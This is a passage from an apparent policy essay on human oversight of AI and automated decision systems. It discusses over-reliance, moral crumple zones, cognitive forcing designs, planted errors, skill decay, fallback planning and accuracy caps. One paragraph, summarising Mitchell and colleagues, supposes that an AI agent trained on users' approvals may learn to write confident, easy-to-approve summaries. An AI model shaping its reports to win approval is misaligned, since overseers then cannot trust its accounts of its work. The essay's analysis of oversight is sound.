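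Michigan's record partly supports Green, because its investigators approved thousands of fraud findings that the agency later reversed. But the agency reversed an even larger share of the findings the computer made alone, so weak oversight may have been better than none. Green's objection is therefore a stronger argument against approving a bad system on the grounds that someone will oversee it than against overseeing a system already in use.

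Overseers may also take the blame for errors they couldn't prevent. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", because the operator shields the technology from blame much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver in a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misjudged what was happening and received much of the blame. If the law holds the nearest human responsible, manufacturers have less reason to fix design flaws like this one.

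*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. An agent works through many steps faster than its user can read them, and it repeatedly asks her for permission to continue. She gets tired of approving and stops reading. She also no longer does the work herself, so she becomes less able to recognise a mistake. If the developer counts her approvals as successes when training the next version, that version may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

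The last step is a prediction, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. The evidence that experts lose skill is also weaker than the slogan "oversight degrades the overseer" implies. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions while a plan is under way. This explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it.

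### Getting people to think first

The best-known remedy for over-reliance is to make people form a judgment before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people, who chose an ingredient to replace in a meal to lower its carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, these three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who were shown a suggestion with an explanation from the start. They still accepted some wrong suggestions, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

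A later study found a drawback to having people record their own answer before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

The value of such a prompt therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it leads staff to reject 30 more of every 100 wrong recommendations, but also 5 more of every 100 right ones. If the AI is wrong in 10 percent of 1,000 cases, staff reject 30 more wrong recommendations and 45 more right ones. If both mistakes do equal harm, the prompt is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven (5 divided by 35). With a very accurate AI, a hospital should use the prompt only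 in cases where following bad advice is much worse than ignoring good advice.

Feedback seems to help too, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, but in most workplaces people don't find out straight away whether the AI was right. An employer can provide quick feedback by planting errors, a method that Mitchell and colleagues recommend and that airport security already uses when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags. The pharmacist who needed 33 hours of checking to catch one real error would catch a planted error about every 100 minutes if one prescription in 50 contained one. He would have more reason to stay alert, and his manager would find out if he didn't. The pharmacy must remove every planted error before a patient gets the drug. Good results show only that staff notice the kinds of error it planted.

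Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people take to review each output and how often they disagree with it. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to improve the numbers. Staff could leave each case open for a minute without reading it.

### Practice without the machine

Airlines and nuclear plants already have rules on practice. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was. The study didn't assign pilots to practise, so part of the link could have another cause, such as keener pilots choosing to fly by hand more often.

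Flying by hand may train the wrong skill, since the pilots in Casner's simulator study had more trouble with the thinking than with the controls. To practise the thinking, pilots need to diagnose simulated failures.

Encouraging people to practice without automation may achieve little if nobody checks whether they do. In 2016, US government auditors found that the aviation regulator could not determine how often pilots flew manually. US rules for reactor operators are stricter. To stay active, an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year. The shift rule ensures recent experience but doesn't require anyone to work without automation, so a hospital that copied it would also need to have clinicians handle some cases without AI.

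### Evidence before use

The case for requiring evidence is strongest where testing is cheap. Michigan could have checked 20 of its computer's fraud findings by hand before relying on them. About 17 would have been wrong, given the later reversal rate of 85 percent. A safety rule requiring this check would have cost the state almost nothing and could have spared tens of thousands of people a false accusation.

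Testing for rare errors takes much more work, because a test can require tens of thousands of cases, and a new version of the system may need the same test again. American regulators let makers of medical software get some future changes approved in advance, together with a plan for testing them. This saves time on predictable updates but is less useful when an update changes the model's behaviour in ways its maker didn't expect.

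Before an AI system is used in critical decisions, there should be proof that it does less harm than the best available alternative, but it need not be nearly perfect. The MASAI trial provides good evidence that AI meets this standard in mammogram screening. Nobody can run a trial of nuclear war, so requiring such proof for launch decisions would in effect permanently ban AI from them.

Regulators could approve AI systems for a few years at a time, because no trial can show in advance how a system's users will change. To renew the approval, a hospital would have to report how accurate the software is on its own patients and how well its doctors do without the software. Small hospitals would struggle with the cost and might need to pool their results.

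### A fallback that works

A country can require organisations to have a fallback without banning any use of AI. Since January 2025, EU banks and other financial firms have had to plan how they would leave a supplier they rely on for important functions, and to test their continuity plans regularly. The Anthropic dispute shows that a government can cut off a supplier whose software still works, so such plans need to cover more than technical faults.

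Without a requirement, an organisation may let its fallback decay even if it is well managed. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. When the checker is very good, human skill adds little on an ordinary day, so the organisation pays for less practice. These are their simulated results:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After ten periods without it |
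|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The managers in this model let staff get out of practice because doing so works out best on average, not because they are complacent. They know that skills fade, and they bear the full consequences of every missed error. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the worst. While their checkers are down, however, the first misses 41.3 percent and the second 23.0 percent.

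Requiring the organisation with the best checker to be able to catch at least half of all errors during a failure would raise its costs by about 15 percent. The other two would pay nothing extra, because they already keep enough skill. The figures depend on assumed values, but they suggest that a regulator can't rely on well-run organisations, especially those with the best AI, to keep a fallback voluntarily.

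Retraining people after a failure can't serve as a fallback, because training takes time. Suppose staff lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training starts to help only four periods after a failure begins. To stay at or above the minimum skill level until then, they must start about 37 percent above it (1 divided by 0.9³ is 1.37).

An organisation can also reduce the skill it needs by being more cautious during a failure. In the model, staff who normally use the best checker catch 21.5 percent of errors without it if they wrongly flag 5 percent of sound cases, and 50.6 percent if they wrongly flag 20 percent. In 1,000 scans that include ten cancers, they would find about five cancers instead of two, but send about 200 healthy people for further tests instead of 50. A clinic can also postpone routine scans until the software is back, so that it hardly needs a human fallback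 for them.

An organisation has to test staff without the AI to find out whether its fallback works. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without are enough to distinguish staff who would catch half the errors from staff who would catch 90 percent. That is too few cases to measure how much skill staff lose from one period to the next.

Even a well-tested fallback helps only if someone knows the system has failed and has time to act. A fallback would not have saved the airmen whom the Patriot missile system shot down, because the system's crew didn't know the software was wrong. Testing the AI on new cases can reveal a hidden fault, but probably not within the minute the crew had to act.

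### A moratorium and a cap on accuracy

One unusual proposal is to make AI less accurate on purpose. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, very good personal advice from AI stops people from building the general knowledge that everyone needs. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of the model, the best policy starts with a temporary moratorium, so that people can rebuild general knowledge until it can sustain itself. It then permanently caps the AI's accuracy at the level that leaves people best off.

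The moratorium makes sense only if there is a tipping point and knowledge has fallen below it. Nobody knows whether people's effort to learn falls sharply enough for a tipping point to exist, and there is no evidence that any high-stakes profession is near one. A moratorium would deprive patients of AI's benefits to prevent a collapse that might not happen.

A regulator would have a similar problem setting the cap, because the right level depends on how fast knowledge goes out of date and how much AI adds to it, and nobody can estimate these well. The cap would also be very hard to defend to patients. If software could give the right advice to 99 patients in 100 and the law held it to 95, four more in every 100 would get wrong advice so that doctors kept learning. People could also avoid the rule by using a model from another country.

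The worry behind the proposal can be reasonable even if the remedy isn't. In the same model, better sharing of what people learn reduces the risk of collapse and always leaves people better off. A hospital could therefore pay its doctors to write up unusual cases, including those its AI got wrong, without giving any patient worse advice.
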